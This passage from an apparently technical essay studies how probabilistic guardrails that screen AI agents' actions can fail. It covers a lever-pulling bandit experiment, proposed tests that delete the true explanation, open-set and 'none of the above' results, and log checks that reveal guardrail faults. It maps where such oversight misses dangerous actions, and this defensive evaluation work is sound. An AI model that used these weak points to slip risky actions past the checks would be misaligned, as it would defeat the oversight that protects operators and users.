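| Highest-product | Few | Low, as with α near 0 |

Even with a guardrail that uses the true explanation, the agent dies often at C = 0.1, because it can take approved risks repeatedly. The guardrail allows levers with an average reward of 2, and 25 pulls of such a lever have about a 35% chance of causing at least one explosion. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every pull had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of episodes would end in one. Deaths also lower the reward at high α, because the agent dies too early to collect much.

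They also checked how often the plausible-set estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. Proposition 4.5 guarantees this with a probability of at least 1 − α/p, where p is the true string's prior. Here p is 1/1,024, so the bound is 1 − 1,024α, which is negative and therefore uninformative for any α above about 0.001. In another 10,000 episodes, with an agent that chose at random and no rejections or deaths, larger values of α gave a high enough estimate much more often than the guarantee requires. But these successes came mostly from the milder levers. For levers with a true chance of harm of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so a guardrail can have a good overall record and still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions.

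This experiment doesn't test the reserved probability r, because the true string is always among the 1,024 on the list. The experimenters also draw that string from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the averaging guardrail's p is right on average. The correct r is zero, and a reserve could only make the estimates less accurate.

### Deleting the true string

The following design is hypothetical and has no results. In a fixed share of episodes, the experimenter deletes the true string from the guardrail's list before the first pull. This share is the correct prior reserve, r₀. If it is 2%, a starting reserve of 0.02 is correct, 0.005 is too low, and 0.1 is too high.

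Deleting only the true string is a mild test. Ten other strings differ from it in a single place, and the posterior would tend to concentrate on one of these. The guardrail would then be right about every lever without the feature at that place and off by 1 for the rest. An error of 1 can still change a decision. If a lever with an average of 3 looks like one with an average of 2, then at C = 0.1 the guardrail would approve a 13% risk that it estimated at 1.7%.

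A harder version also deletes the strings closest to the truth. There are 11 strings within one place of it (including the true string), 56 within two and 176 within three. Deleting other strings at random is less likely to remove every close approximation. With half of them gone, the chance of losing all ten nearest strings is about 0.1%, and with 90% gone it is about 35%. The experimenter should vary both the distance and the share deleted at random, because a long list can have a large gap around the truth and a short one can still contain a good approximation.

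*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses a similar method for exam questions. It puts the answers to many questions into one pool, deletes the correct answers to a chosen share of the questions, and lets the model reply "none" without telling it how often that is right. Since the experimenters know what they deleted, they can count false answers and false abstentions exactly. They also compare the results with multiple-choice versions in which the number of options doesn't reveal a deletion. The bandit needs the same precaution. In episodes where the true string stays, the experimenter should delete the same number of strings around a false one, so that the length of the list doesn't reveal whether the true string is missing.

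Each rule then needs a value of u. The worst-case rule uses u = 1. For the base-rate rule, the experimenter can measure b in a separate batch of episodes with deletions. A randomly chosen lever has about a 0.17 chance of exploding per pull, but the rate will be higher among the levers the agent proposes, because the agent looks for large rewards.

The interval rule can use the features the agent sees. A lever with only two features set to one can't have an average above 2, so its u is at most 0.017, whatever the hidden string is. With five features set to one, u can be as high as about 0.81. These ranges assume that the truth is still a string of ten zeros and ones. An even harder version could break that assumption by giving some levers an eleventh feature that nobody can see.

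The table shows the highest p at which each rule approves a lever when C is 0.1. It uses b = 0.17 and, to keep the comparison simple, a single range for u, from 0.05 to 0.4.

| Reserve r at the time of the pull | Worst-case rule | Base-rate rule | Interval rule escalates if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.082 | 0.099 | between 0.094 and 0.101 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.096 | between 0.084 and 0.103 |
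| 0.2 | refuses everything | 0.083 | between 0.025 and 0.113 |
| 0.5 | refuses everything | 0.030 | at most 0.15 |

With r = 0.02, the rules give different answers only for levers with p between about 0.082 and 0.101, and it would take a great many episodes to tell the rules apart. The test should therefore include larger reserves. It should also deliberately set r and u wrong, for example to a quarter of the correct value and to four times it, in every combination, because engineers will rarely have the right values for a real server and need a rule that does well without them.

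Four measures would be enough:

- missed harms: how often the guardrail approves a lever whose true chance of exploding is above C, and how many explosions follow
- needless refusals: how often it refuses a lever that the cheating guardrail would allow
- escalations: the share of pulls that go to a reviewer
- reward per episode

Using each lever's true chance of exploding as well as the observed explosions reduces noise, because a lever with a 45% chance often doesn't explode. A simulated reviewer could stop dangerous levers with a set probability s and use up some reward each time. The agent also needs a way to skip a pull. In the original experiment, the episode ends when the guardrail rejects every lever, which penalizes refusal unusually heavily. *Learning When Not to Learn* has a more suitable model for settings where one action can do irreparable damage, because the agent can abstain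 in any round for a reward of zero.

If the experimenter deletes the true explanation in 2% of 10,000 episodes, only 200 episodes test the rule for u. It is better to run 10,000 episodes with the true explanation and 10,000 without it, report the two sets of results separately, and weight them 98 to 2 for a combined score.

The experimenter knows which strings are in the catch-all and can easily calculate their average likelihood, so Salmon's problem does not arise. After every pull, the experimenter can compute the correct r and compare it with the guardrail's value. This would separate errors in r from errors in u, which is very hard to do outside a simulation.

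Engineers could run a rougher version on a real guardrail. They would take old requests for which investigators have established the true explanation, remove that explanation from the list and rerun the decision. This test covers only explanations that somebody eventually found, which are probably easier to think of than the rest.

### Experiments with a missing class or answer

Researchers have run deletion tests of this kind on classifiers and language models. Most of the results are relevant to r, because they measure how well a system detects that the right answer is missing, but they provide little information about u. In these tests, abstaining is always correct when the answer is missing, whereas a guardrail should often approve an action despite a missing explanation, because many unknown situations are harmless.

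The closest match is open-set recognition, in which a system must classify images of known classes and reject images of classes it has never seen. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, and 50 known and 50 unknown types of aircraft. A standard classifier, which rejects images when its confidence is low, accepted 16.3% of the unknown birds as known ones. It accepted 44.2% of the unknown birds for which its confidence was at least 0.9, and 86.9% of the unknown aircraft at the same confidence level.

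Chen and colleagues explain that the classifier's probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so high confidence shows only that one known class fits better than the others. A guardrail's posteriors over its represented explanations have the same limitation. A better image encoder didn't solve the problem. On aircraft, it raised the share of known images that the system accepted and classified correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%, but also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns that the system wrongly accepted from 48.4% to 86.9%.

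The paper's method checks whether an image is close enough to known examples of the predicted class. It accepted 19.8% of the high-confidence unknown birds and 7.1% of the high-confidence unknown aircraft, but it also rejected 41.1% of the known birds and 69.8% of the known aircraft. With a threshold strict enough to reject as many known images, the standard classifier's false acceptances fell to 26.1% for birds and 32.6% for aircraft. Much of the improvement therefore came from rejecting more images.

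Suppose a guardrail had an alarm that detected missing explanations as accurately as the standard classifier detected unknown images. On birds, the classifier rejected 83.7% of unknown images and 23.8% of known ones, so an alarm would raise r from 0.02 to about 0.067. On aircraft, it rejected 68.9% and 47.5%, so r would rise only to about 0.029. With u at 0.2, the guardrail would refuse the clean-up script if the alarm had the accuracy measured on birds, but approve it if the alarm had the accuracy measured on aircraft.

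Unknown cases are harder to detect when they resemble known ones. Chen and colleagues' method accepted none of the texture images they used as a check, since these look nothing like birds or aircraft. Many tests use such easy unknowns; *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), for example, pairs handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. The server with the shared folder is a much harder case, because its logs match those of a disposable machine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate unknown images from known ones if the two overlap completely in the features it uses.

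A guardrail that gets its explanations from a language model might also ask the model whether any of them fits. Results on multiple-choice questions suggest that the model's reply would be unreliable. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised the 28.5% to 57.7%. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models answered questions about videos and detected a missing answer between 18.2% and 29.6% of the time across four placements of the options. Their confidence was about the same whether or not the correct answer was among the options, so one minus a model's confidence would be a poor estimate of r.

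Telling models that mistakes will be penalised may not be enough to make them abstain either. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option and penalised wrong choices. The gap between a model's accuracy on the original questions and its rate of abstention on the altered ones ranged from 2.4 to 30.3 percentage points. Models sometimes chose a wrong option even when they had reliably answered the original question correctly.

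More data can make a wrong model's results less reliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) fits a statistical model to the record of AI agents' missions and calculates a floor for the probability that every part succeeds. The floor should be at or below the true probability 95% of the time. When the model was right, the floor held in 94% to 96% of 200 repetitions at each sample size. When the model was wrong, it held in 36% of repetitions with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. The model's evidence looked the same whether the model was right or wrong, so no check based on that evidence could have found the error. The extra missions only reduced the uncertainty around a wrong figure. The second silent month on the server has a similar effect.

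Gradual changes in the inputs can also cause errors, even if every class is still on the list. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that can abstain on increasingly corrupted images, and on cancer scans from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers got worse at abstaining on difficult cases and were confidently wrong more often.

A guardrail can sometimes work well on topics missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and tests it after removing four randomly chosen risk topics from its training data. On three of the four, it did about as well as with full training, presumably because unsafe prompts on different topics have something in common. On copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. The three good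 results give some support to estimating base rates from similar cases, but engineers wouldn't know beforehand which missing topic would cause a large drop in accuracy.

An interval can widen automatically when a case is unfamiliar. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that returns a set of probability distributions for each input and then plans for the worst one. It weights training examples by their similarity to the input and keeps every distribution that explains them at least a fraction α as well as the best one does. The set is wider when there are fewer similar examples. The researchers report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions and lost little average performance in tests that included distribution shift.

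For the server, this method is closely related to the earlier 3/n bound. If the script ran on 300 similar machines without harm and α is 0.05, the set contains every chance of harm up to about 0.01. With only three similar machines, it extends to about 0.63. A server with few similar machines would therefore get a wide interval and go to a reviewer. But the machine with the shared folder resembles hundreds of machines the script didn't harm, so it would get a narrow interval that misses its true chance of harm.

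### Signs of failure in the logs

A company that already runs a guardrail can check its records for problems if it logs p, r, u and the outcome for every decision.

The worst-case rule usually fails by refusing almost everything, including requests to read the server's clock. If r is the same for all requests and above C, the log contains no approvals. If r varies, approvals depend almost entirely on r rather than p. If r drops to exactly zero after one harmless run, the guardrail has a different fault. It has used u = 1 to update the reserve as well as to make the decision, so its later approvals include no allowance for missing explanations.

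With the base-rate rule, the main sign is more harm than expected among actions with a low r. Suppose p is 0.001 and b is 0.2 for all the actions in this invented log:

| r at approval | Approved actions | Expected harms | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 500 | 4 or 5 | 5 |

The gap in the first row is too large to be chance. Suppose investigators find that the true explanation was missing in 40 of the 50 harmful cases, when the guardrail's figures imply only 10. Either r or the base rate b was too low, but the investigators can't tell which from the harmful cases alone, so they also have to examine a random sample of the harmless approvals. If they estimate from the sample that the explanation was missing in 200 of the 10,000 cases, b was right at 0.2 and r should have been 0.02. If they estimate only 50, r was right and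 b should have been 0.8. The worst-case rule can produce the same pattern if r is too low, since r is its only protection against missing explanations.

For the interval rule, engineers should plot the interval's width, r(u₂ − u₁), over time. If 300 audited cases with a missing explanation have all been harmless and the upper end for u is still 1, either nobody is updating the range or the set contains priors so strong that the audits barely change them. If the interval widens as the server's log gets longer, that suggests a contaminated prior with no cap on how well an unlisted explanation may fit. Engineers should also check whether the reviewers approve nearly every escalated request within seconds.

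None of this helps with harm that nobody notices, because the log records it as a harmless run. To estimate how much harm the log misses, a company could set up a few test machines that share a folder of dummy files with a mock live system, and submit the clean-up script to them at random times. If the guardrail approves the script and the log still shows no harm three months later, the company has found a fault in both the guardrail and the log.
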